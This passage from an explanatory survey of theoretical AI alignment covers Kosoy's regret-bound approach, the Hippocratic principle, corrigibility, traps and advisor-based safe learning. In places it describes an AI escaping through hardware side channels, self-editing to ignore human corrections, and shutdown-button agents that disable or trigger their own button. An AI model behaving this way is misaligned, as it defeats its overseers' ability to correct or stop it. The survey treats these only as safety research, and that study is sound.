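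In a discussion with Kosoy, Christiano gave a significant probability to malign hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. The number of questions the agent may have to ask the human grows with this factor, so no human could answer them all. Kosoy accepted that simulators could have a large advantage in locating the agent. She proposed a prior that removes this advantage by giving every hypothesis a generous allowance for specifying where the observations occur. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining mistake in the prior. Kosoy expects most mistakes to affect the true and the malign hypotheses about equally.

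Her 2023 essay adds another approach, making sure that the AI and its user agree about such hypotheses. AIXI describes the world in terms of its own observations. An influential AI of that kind and an ordinary user could end up believing in different simulations, each built around the believer. Kosoy conjectures that this won't happen to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical universe, provided they have similar priors and share most of their evidence. Anyone who simulates the AI's surroundings in enough detail also has to simulate the user, so both should find the simulation about equally plausible. The conjecture is still informal, and it isn't clear that human users are agents of this type.

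Even a good prior leaves part of the problem unsolved, because a practical algorithm can't weigh every hypothesis and has to search for promising ones. In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus*, a 2021 post by Abram Demski, one participant argues that malign subagents could arise by manipulating this search, even if the objective, the prior and the data are all good. Kosoy's reply about priors doesn't cover that case. A regret bound for the algorithm as it really runs, search included, would cover it, so Byrnes hasn't shown that regret bounds are the wrong goal. He has given a good reason to doubt that the usual kind of proof will establish such a bound for an AI that invents concepts. Kosoy's model of metacognitive agents is a start on a different kind of proof, but its assumptions exclude most of the harm that thinking might do.

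### Harm that bypasses the outputs

A regret bound covers what the agent does through its intended output channel, such as text on a screen, but running the computation can have other effects. Byrnes mentions an AI that exploits a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or one that manipulates its computer's memory to emit radio signals. These don't count as actions in the model, so the sum of losses doesn't include them. Metacognitive agents face the same danger when they run programs internally. If such an agent is certain that running a program never has side effects, it might simulate a malign agent that then breaks out of the simulation. Kosoy suggests that slightly randomizing the exact code the agent runs may help.

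To prevent side effects in general, she proposes homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The whole AI would run in encrypted form, and its operators would keep the key somewhere remote and isolated. A program without the key can't control which physical bits its steps produce, so it can't use them to attack the hardware. The method requires encryption that quantum computers can't break, and it assumes that no more powerful kind of computation is physically possible for the AI.

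This protection would make the AI much slower, and Kosoy worries that it couldn't compete with unprotected ones. She thinks it might if hardware is already plentiful when the right algorithms arrive, or if a national or international project has far more computing power than its rivals. If neither happens, engineers could try to formally verify a physical model of the computer and its surroundings, to show that the software can't be hacked from within and that hardly any information leaks out. Some leakage is probably unavoidable, so they would also need to show that the AI could defeat a malign subagent that has only a tiny channel to the outside. Kosoy doesn't yet know what physical assumptions that would take. None of these measures prevents harmful output through the intended channel, which Byrnes considers the harder problem.

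### What low regret implies about an agent's knowledge

Regret measures performance, while Byrnes is worried about what the agent is trying to do. Nayebi (2026) proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that performing well can at least require an agent to have certain knowledge. The agent has to bet on whether n tries of some action in some state will lead to a given next state at most k times or more than k times, and then carry out the tries.

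Suppose the true probability of reaching the next state is 0.3 and n is 100. The best strategy is to bet on "more" for every k up to 29 and on "at most" from 30 on. An observer can infer the probability to within about 0.01 from where the bets switch. An agent with low regret will mostly bet the same way. Nayebi shows that the chance of a wrong bet is at most the regret divided by a number that depends on how far the odds are from even. Essentially the same step limited the chance of harm. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by 1 percent on average and n is 10,000, the theorem limits the average error in the recovered probabilities to about 0.03.

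The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes traps. When n is 1, the agent can do well without an accurate model. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi shows only that it needs a memory that distinguishes situations with different futures. The recovered model also can't be used to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

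Nayebi's result supports Kosoy's approach because it derives a fact about the agent's internals from a regret bound, without examining the algorithm. But that fact concerns only what the agent expects to happen, and an agent that wants to help its user could place the same bets as one that wants to deceive the user.

### Agents that edit themselves

Regret bounds usually assume a fixed learning rule and a fixed hypothesis class. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent that can rewrite its own code can escape such guarantees. It might make itself less sensitive to outside feedback, change how it assigns credit so that corrections count for less, or drop the hypotheses that matter for safety.

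Wang and colleagues' simplest example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. Its learning procedure still runs and it keeps improving at its task, but corrections no longer change what it does. Even an agent that isn't hostile has an incentive to make corrections less effective if they tend to lower its reward. Wang and colleagues support the mechanism with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have validated their account on deployed systems. They also point to a related effect in ordinary neural networks, which can lose the ability to learn from new experience over time.

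Their objection applies to a regret bound for one fixed learning rule, but not to a bound on the lifetime regret of the whole process, including its self-edits. An edit that makes the agent ignore correction counts as an action like any other in the derivation of the chance of harm. If the edit causes the user a loss of 0.5, an agent with a regret of 0.001 has at most a 0.2 percent chance of making it. Kosoy likewise proposes treating dangerous self-modifications as traps. To prove a bound on lifetime regret, researchers would have to include the agent's own code in the environment, but standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that nothing in the environment can change that code.

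## Turning an informal wish into a mathematical definition

A regret bound can be a valid theorem even if it uses the wrong utility function or the wrong benchmark. Researchers therefore need some way to judge whether a definition captures what they meant by "aligned" or "safe". They can't prove that it does, because what they meant is an informal idea.

### Tests of a definition

Cryptographers had to turn secrecy into a mathematical definition. An encrypted message should reveal nothing to an eavesdropper, but it isn't obvious what "nothing" means. A scheme could hide the full text of a reply and still reveal whether the reply was yes or no. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition called semantic security. It requires that an eavesdropper who can efficiently compute something about a message from its encrypted form could compute it almost as well knowing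 only the message's length.

Semantic security gives the right answer in clear cases. It rules out public-key schemes that always encrypt the same message in the same way, because an eavesdropper who expects a "yes" or a "no" can encrypt both and see which one matches. Encryption must therefore involve randomness, which seems odd at first but natural given this example. Semantic security also turned out to be equivalent to a very different definition, in which an attacker picks two messages of equal length, sees one of them encrypted, and can't guess which it was with a probability noticeably above one half. Cryptographers could build on semantic security, for instance by proving that a public-key scheme that is secure for one message is secure for many. But security against attackers who can get other messages decrypted required a stronger definition.

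Kosoy judges definitions in much the same way. She adds that if a set of assumptions leads to a rich theory that connects with other fields and proves useful, that is evidence for the assumptions.

Fairness has been harder to define than secrecy. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict who will reoffend. In group A, 50 people in 100 reoffend, and the tool flags 40 of them plus 10 people who don't. In group B, 20 in 100 reoffend, and it flags 16 of them plus 4 who don't. In both groups, 80 percent of flagged people reoffend, and the tool misses 20 percent of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 percent of the people who don't reoffend in group A and only 5 percent in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no imperfect tool can equalize all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Each rate is a plausible measure of fairness, so a theorem that a tool is "fair" means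 little until someone has chosen which rates matter. Nobody yet knows whether defining alignment will be more like defining secrecy or defining fairness.

### The user's utility and the user's beliefs

Kosoy's main proposal, which she calls Criterion A, is that an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. If U is the user's utility function and ζ(μ) is the probability that the user gives to environment μ, the AI's policy π should come close to maximizing

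Σ ζ(μ) E[U | π, μ].

Kosoy ties a powerful AI to the beliefs of a user who knows less because the user has to decide whether to run it, and can only decide on the basis of those beliefs. Judged by them, an AI that meets the criterion is the best one to run. The AI can still come to know far more than the user, because it can gather more evidence. The criterion only requires it to draw the conclusions from that evidence that the user's initial beliefs would support.

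For example, suppose the user is 99 percent sure that a remedy is safe. The AI has a test that comes back positive for 99 percent of toxic substances and 1 percent of safe ones. After one positive result, anyone who started from the user's beliefs should think the remedy equally likely to be toxic or safe. After a second, independent positive result, they should be 99 percent sure that it is toxic. An AI that meets Criterion A then withholds the remedy, even if the user never sees the results. The criterion protects users from an AI's strange beliefs, but if the user started out completely certain that the remedy was safe, no result could change that, and the AI would hand it over.

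One objection is that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers but couldn't explain how would have to not buy the ticket. That depends on how it knows them. If it has evidence that would convince the user, Criterion A requires it to buy the ticket. If its prior just happened to favor those numbers, the user can't distinguish it from an overconfident AI that is wrong.

Criterion A divides alignment into alignment of values and alignment of beliefs. The first, which Kosoy calls axiological alignment, is roughly what others call outer alignment. The second, epistemic alignment, is closely related to inner alignment and in her view implies it. Suppose an action gains 0.5 if the world is a certain simulation and loses 0.5 if it is not. An AI that thinks the simulation is 90 percent likely expects to gain 0.4, while a user who thinks it is 1 percent likely expects to lose 0.49. The AI is misaligned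 even if its utility function is exactly right, so the definition covers malign hypotheses without mentioning them.

In the discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one participant suggests that any definition of alignment should count an exact copy of a person as aligned with that person. Under Criterion A, the copy is aligned if the person cares only about the state of the world. If the person wants money in their own pocket, the copy will want it in the copy's pocket, and the criterion isn't met. This exception seems correct, since the two would be rivals.

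Kosoy herself pointed out a more serious weakness. A regret bound based on the user's beliefs guarantees nothing if those beliefs are too complex for the AI's hypothesis class to model accurately. An AI in a middle range of capability could then be strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to understand that the user would object. She therefore wanted a second criterion to hold as well.

### No worse than the user alone

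The second criterion is the Hippocratic principle. An AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation and by the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. To state this formally, let h be a hypothesis about the user and the world, with prior probability ζ(h). Let T be any event at which someone might stop and take stock, such as the user switching the AI off. Write A(h) for the expected value, as the user would judge it, of the situation at T if the user works alone, and B(h) for its expected value if the AI is running. The principle requires that, for every T,

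Σ ζ(h) max(0, A(h) − B(h)) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small number.

The maximum with zero stops gains under one hypothesis from making up for losses under another. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI improves matters by 0.3 under one and worsens them by 0.1 under the other. The average effect is an improvement of 0.1, but the sum counts only the loss and comes to 0.05, so the AI fails if ε is 0.01. Gains can still offset losses within a single hypothesis, so the formula allows fair gambles.

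The value at T has to include future prospects. Otherwise an AI could leave the present untouched but destroy opportunities that a better AI might have used later. Kosoy's earlier version of the idea, which she called dangerousness, makes this explicit. It compares following the AI until some event with following a baseline policy until the same event, and assumes that in both cases the best policy, as the user sees it, takes over afterward.

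She motivates the principle with a choice between running an AI that meets it and continuing to look for a better design. Looking for a better design is one of the things the user could do alone, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least about as good. This argument works only if the user judges their own prospects well. Suppose a user has a 60 percent chance of success alone but believes it is 40 percent. An AI that offers a 50 percent chance would then meet the principle but lower the user's chance of success.

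An AI can also satisfy the principle by handing every decision back to the user, so it needs a separate requirement that the AI be useful. Kosoy's algorithm for the principle, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, is meant to do better by nudging the user's own course toward success. The benchmark is also dangerous if people left to themselves are likely to cause a disaster.

### Corrigibility

Researchers have been trying for longer to formalize corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with a shutdown button to shut down when someone presses it and otherwise pursue its normal task. The agent should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any system it builds should obey the button too.

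A simple design gives the agent two utility functions, one for its task and one for shutting down, and a button that determines which one applies. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.8 from the task and 0.1 from being shut down, with a 10 percent chance that someone presses the button. Its expected utility is 0.73. If it can disable the button for a utility penalty of 0.01, its expected utility rises to 0.79, so it disables the button. Raising the utility of shutdown to 1 makes matters worse, because the agent then presses the button itself.

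A better design, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. When someone presses it, the agent receives a bonus of exactly 0.7, so it expects 0.8 in both cases and has no incentive to disable the button. But it also has no incentive to repair a broken button or to build one into a successor.

The bonus also creates another problem, because it depends on how well the agent expects to do if nobody presses the button. Suppose that good days, worth 0.9, and bad days, worth 0.5, are equally likely. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button on every bad day, then days without a press are always good. The expected utility without a press rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the bonus raises the other case to match. The agent therefore increases its overall expected utility by 0.2 by having itself shut down half of the time. Soares and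 colleagues could remove this incentive by basing the bonus on what would happen if something forced the button to stay unpressed. But the agent still had no reason to keep the button working, and they concluded that none of their proposals met all the requirements.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) offers a set of values that does meet them, even when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and acts over many steps. He gives the agent five utility functions in a strict order of priority, rather than making it indifferent. Deference to humans comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and finally the task. Large gaps between their weights enforce the order and give the agent a reason to repair a broken switch. For example, if the whole task is worth at most 1 and a working switch is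 worth 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of losing the switch lowers expected utility by 2, which is more than the task can add.

Nayebi keeps the list short because he had shown in other work that alignment gets harder as the number of objectives grows, even for agents with unlimited computing power. His guarantee tolerates some error in the learned utility functions and in the agent's planning, but only if the errors are small in the situations the agent actually brings about. People still have to say what counts as deference or as low impact. He also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

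Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural concept because a mistake that spoils an AI's values could also spoil its willingness to be corrected. Designers who want to be able to correct such mistakes therefore have to assume that some part of the design is sound, and "corrigible" has no definite meaning until they say which part. If that part is the AI's information about what the user does and wants, she argues, the Hippocratic principle already gives a form of corrigibility. If the user tries to switch the AI off, it could comply, stall without doing permanent damage, or do something irreversible to the user. Irreversible harm would violate the principle, and so would stalling for long, because value is lost in the meantime. So the AI would at most stall briefly before complying.

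The two formalizations treat that brief delay differently. An agent built to Nayebi's design defers even when the user is making a mistake, while a Hippocratic agent may resist if it is highly confident that resisting does no harm. Separate attempts to define semantic security turned out to be equivalent, a test that definitions of corrigibility have not passed so far.

### Whether people have utility functions

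Criterion A and the Hippocratic principle both assume that the user has a utility function, and many people doubt that humans do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that some values can't be measured on one scale. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two had equal utility, adding $500 to the law salary should settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. The paper also argues that a rational agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes aligning AI with standards suited to its social role instead.

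Kosoy regards expected utility as a well-justified model. Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage derive it from a few plausible assumptions, and game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning theory all build on it. She notes that people usually try to change when they learn that they have behaved irrationally, which suggests that the irrationality comes from limited thinking or noise and isn't part of what they want. She also argues that anyone who calls an AI "good" or "safe" assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. Those values don't have to be exactly defined, just as physicists can talk about the sun's center of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

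That last argument shows that people must have values of some kind, but not that a single number can represent them. The values of the person choosing between law and music are incomplete. Kosoy handles such cases by starting with the simplest model and extending it only when it clearly fails. She has extended it at least once, for users who change their minds in ways that no consistent set of beliefs explains. The extension treats the user at each point in the history as a separate player in a game, with their own preferences and beliefs. She asks critics for either a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't handle. Standards for social roles are an alternative, but someone would have to formalize them too before anyone could prove a bound. Existing roles also offer little guidance on actions that nobody has ever been able to take.

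Even if people have utility functions, an AI may be unable to work out what they are. A person's behavior depends on what they want and on how they make decisions, and an observer sees only the behavior. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that, for any behavior, some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one available. One is that the person is rational and wants to do exactly what they do, and another is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because these explanations fit every possible observation.

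Kosoy responds by scoring explanations on more than simplicity. A candidate utility function's score is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest policy that does at least as well by that function as the person does, minus the bits needed to describe the function and the person's prior. Suppose that a chess player's policy takes a million bits to describe, that no policy shorter than 400,000 bits plays as well, and that the goal of winning and the player's prior together take 1,000 bits. Wanting to win then scores 399,000. Wanting to lose scores below zero, because a very short program can resign on the first move. Wanting to do exactly what the player does also scores about zero or less, because describing that wish takes as many bits as describing the policy itself.

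This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that an observer needs some assumption beyond behavior and simplicity. Kosoy assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The assumption is reasonable, but it is still only conjectured to pick out the right utility function. Her first precise version of the conjecture was false because, as a reader pointed out, behavior can't distinguish between utility functions that differ only on events the agent never brings about. Another reader objected that a short program that searches for good actions would score low on her measure however capable it was. Kosoy agreed, and said that a realistic measure must also count computing time. She also expects the method to be exact only for perfect agents, who don't need help.

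### Definitions under optimization

In *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022), John Wentworth argues that a definition must still capture the concept when something powerful optimizes for it. This test matters more for AI than for most uses of a definition. Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an engineer wants a device to leak nothing about it. The engineer checks that the device's output has no correlation with the number. A device that outputs the square of the number passes this check, yet it reveals whether the number is 0, which is 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in the secret. Zero correlation is a decent test for leaks that nobody designed, but an optimizer can get around it. Requiring zero mutual information rules out all such leaks, because mutual information measures every kind of statistical dependence. Semantic security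 also passes Wentworth's test, since it covers every efficient eavesdropper.

An imperfect definition of what people want could fail far more seriously. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy for the designer's true reward, where both rewards depend only on outcomes. They call the AI's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. In the first, the AI knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. In the second, the AI knows the world well but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume the second baseline is much worse, because a highly capable robot might rearrange the whole world to produce images that a random reward function happens to favor.

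Let s be the threshold. Let q be the average true reward under the second baseline plus half its standard deviation, and let p be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the AI avoids catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. A simple case shows why. Suppose that outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and that only the outcomes in one group will turn out to be achievable. Suppose also that a safe outcome is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so to reach an average of s, the proxy's favorite outcome has to be safe in at least a share s of the groups. The bracket is the least number of bits per group that this takes, and the total grows with the number of groups.

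How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. With s = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. If identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte, the same calculation gives about half a billion terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Human values aren't like that, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same reward, where p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. That is plausible for nearly identical outcomes, but a capable agent could reach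 a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" in most environments. If p is one half, the bound falls to 8 bits. However, the second theorem assumes that the agent already knows which outcomes belong to each group, and defining "nobody gets hurt" precisely is the kind of problem the designer started with.

Both theorems apply to a proxy that the designer fixes before the AI learns about its environment. Criterion A instead refers to the utility function of a user about whom the AI can keep learning. The paper suggests continual learning of this kind as a possible remedy but doesn't prove that it works.

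They do prove that limiting how hard the AI optimizes can help. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of a proxy and a limit beats the first baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The limit works by penalizing the AI for straying from those policies. Developers often penalize a language model for straying from an earlier version of itself, which is less reliable. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty can fail when the earlier version is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. In unfamiliar situations, the predictor has little basis for predicting what that person would do, so it gives some probability to many kinds of behavior, and the AI can choose a harmful one with little penalty. The paper's experiments on a language model suggest that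 the problem is relevant in practice. It proposes a stricter rule, "don't do anything I mightn't do", under which the AI avoids an action if the trusted person might not take it.

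## Irreversible mistakes and guarantees that rely on a human advisor

The main reason to confine an AI to what a trusted person might do is that no agent can learn safely from its own experience alone when a mistake can be permanent.

### Two buttons

Hutter's heaven-and-hell example can be modeled as two worlds, each with buttons A and B. Pressing A leads to heaven in the first world, and pressing B leads to heaven in the second. Pressing the other button, or neither within one minute, leads to hell. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it presses a button, so its probabilities a and b of pressing A and B are the same in both. If we ignore rewards during the minute, its regrets in the two worlds are 1 − a and 1 − b. These add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half. With ten buttons and ten worlds, each with a different correct button, the regrets add up to at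 least 9, so the agent's regret is at least 0.9 in some world.

More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent can't observe anything in time to tell the worlds apart. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most regret bounds avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or take the agent's earlier mistakes as given when calculating regret. Under that last definition, an agent in hell has no further regret. Neither approach suits a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless engineers can train it in a simulation that captures everything relevant about the real world.

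### Exploring until something breaks

The weaker standard requires an agent to eventually act optimally from whatever situation it has ended up in. The 2011 negative result on this standard applies to deterministic agents, and some agents that randomize can meet the standard in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that meeting it is itself dangerous.

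Suppose such an agent keeps having the chance to try some maneuver but tries it only 20 times in its life. Another computable world matches the real one until the 21st attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent sees nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it never makes the 21st attempt in the other world either. It therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward there and never comes to act optimally, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent must make a 21st attempt and, by the same argument, every attempt after that.

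If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the opportunities eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to reach that state.

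The theorem assumes that rewards in the real world never settle near the maximum, because an agent whose rewards did settle there could stop exploring. It also applies to an infinite lifetime and doesn't specify how soon the disaster comes. Still, it shows that designers shouldn't ask for this kind of optimality in a dangerous world. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never rule it out. An agent held to this standard would have to test it, and to keep testing it if it survived.

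### Handing decisions to an advisor

People already know a good deal about which mistakes are permanent, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy's method lets the agent draw on it by handing single decisions to an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the advisor choose from the same set of actions. When the advisor chooses, the agent sees the choice and the resulting state. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* illustrates the shared set of actions with a human and an AI that can press the same keys on a keyboard. A human and a robot cooking together wouldn't fit this setup, because they act at the same time and moving a robot arm isn't the same action as moving a human one.

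The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and a known reward for each state. The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. Kosoy assumes that in every state the advisor takes only actions that preserve the best long-run reward still attainable, and so never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that the advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε, which may be small.

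The algorithm works as follows.

1. At the start of each stretch of T rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still holds gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, it acts. Otherwise it hands over.
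3. After each round, it updates its beliefs on the new state and on anything the advisor did.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that includes the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the check, or hands over, until the stretch ends.

Drawing a hypothesis at random would be reckless without the check. A reader of Kosoy's 2018 essay pointed out that an agent that gave a 5 percent probability to nuclear war being beneficial would start a war in about one of every twenty stretches. The check limits the agent to actions that the advisor might really take, as long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. Those actions are safe by the first assumption.

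Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 each round for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, but it knows that the advisor always takes the safe one. Whichever action the agent considers first, the advisor would never take it under one of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent lets the advisor choose. The advisor's choice rules out one hypothesis, and the agent repeats that action on its own from then on.

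Handovers stay rare because the agent learns from each one. It hands over only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is right. The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at ln N, and each handover reduces it by at least order ηε on average. The expected number of handovers is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε).

With well-chosen values of T and η, and a discount factor close enough to 1, the regret is at most

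C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

whichever hypothesis is true. Here A is the number of actions, τ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, even if the advisor is mediocre. An agent that always handed over couldn't achieve this. With slot machines, for example, every pull is safe, so an advisor who pulls machines at random satisfies both assumptions, and copying that advisor would never reveal which machine is best.

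The bound on regret falls slowly as the horizon grows. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an ε of 0.1, a τ of 9 and a C of 1, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) has to be about 4.6 trillion rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. At one round per second, that is about 146,000 years. Much of this comes from requiring the bound to hold for every hypothesis. If it only has to hold on average over the ten, 460 million rounds are enough. The number of handovers grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs about ten times as many.

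The theorem also assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and designers have to fix the horizon in advance because T and η depend on it. The agent knows the reward function, so the result deals with traps but not with learning what the user wants.

### The best of five

Kosoy designed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, her method for advisors who do sometimes walk into traps, to satisfy the Hippocratic principle.

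The human forecasts success and failure while working. The AI draws five samples of what the human might do next and carries out the one with the best prospects. This is a form of quantilization, in which an agent picks from the better part of an ordinary range of behavior instead of searching all possible actions for the best one.

Suppose the human, working alone, has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI can cause one only if at least one of its five samples is disastrous. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, and it can never be more than five times the human's risk. This limit holds even if the AI's ranking of the samples is badly wrong. With 100 samples, the chance would be 63 percent, so the protection depends on keeping the number of samples small.

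Whether a risk of up to 5 percent is worth taking depends on what the AI adds and on what else can go wrong. Suppose that in each hour the human alone succeeds with probability s, causes a disaster with probability f, and falls victim to some outside danger, such as someone else's unaligned AI, with probability r. The work goes on until one of these happens, so the chance of eventual success is s/(s + f + r). With the AI's help, s grows by a factor g and f by a factor of at most 5, while r stays the same. The chance of success is then at least gs/(gs + 5f + r), which is higher than the human's own chance if

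(g − 1) r > (5 − g) f.

If the AI doubles the hourly chance of success, s, the trade is guaranteed to raise the chance of eventual success only when the outside danger, r, is more than three times the human's own risk, f. With s and f at 1 percent and r at 6 percent, the chance of eventual success rises from 12.5 percent to at least 15.4 percent. With the same s and f but no outside danger, it could fall from 50 percent to 29 percent.

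These are worst cases, in which a disastrous sample always looks like the best one. If the human's forecasts of near-term danger are accurate, the AI can use them to avoid such samples, and f may not grow at all. But the limit requires the samples to resemble what the human would actually do. If the human would do something disastrous 0.1 percent of the time, but the AI's model of the human puts the chance at 2 percent, five samples allow a risk of almost 10 percent, compared with half a percent if the model were accurate.

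### Avoiding what has never happened

An agent can also protect itself by being wary of anything unprecedented. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps just enough of its most probable hypotheses for their total probability to reach a threshold β, say 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

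Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it relies on a mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result is better than its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

To see why this makes the agent safe, take any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward afterward. Both fit all the data so far, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, which Cohen and Hutter call c. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else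 or asks the mentor. Like a malign hypothesis, μ_E fits the past data but makes a false prediction about what comes next, though in this case the false prediction protects people.

With w for the prior probability of μ, the chance that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β)/(cw).

A computer must be able to detect E within time and memory limits that the designers choose, but nobody has to define E for the agent or even be able to recognize it. The agent must be extremely cautious, however. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 1 percent requires a β within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor chooses every action, so that the agent is already fairly sure of the true environment when it takes over.

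In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, the agent comes to favor the first. But the theorems don't bound how long this takes, and no practical algorithm can compute the agent's choices in general.

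*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives rates and a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected future reward, scaled as before, falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts in its place. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of getting −999 forever is enough to trigger this even if the reward would otherwise always be 1, since 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor for short periods, less and less often, to learn what its mentors can do.

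Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows roughly as T^(2/3). The agent also never causes an event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe therefore doubles the required L.

There is a trade-off between the two guarantees. For an event that a 30-bit program can recognize, L is about a billion if C is ignored. If γ is 0.99 and the prior probability of the true environment is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit on the expected number of safety handovers is about 7 trillion. With a single mentor, the bound on how far the agent falls behind is uninformative until about 10⁶¹ steps. The agent may do far better than these bounds guarantee.

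Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable and that it avoids good surprises along with bad ones. The agent may never attempt something new that no mentor can achieve. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

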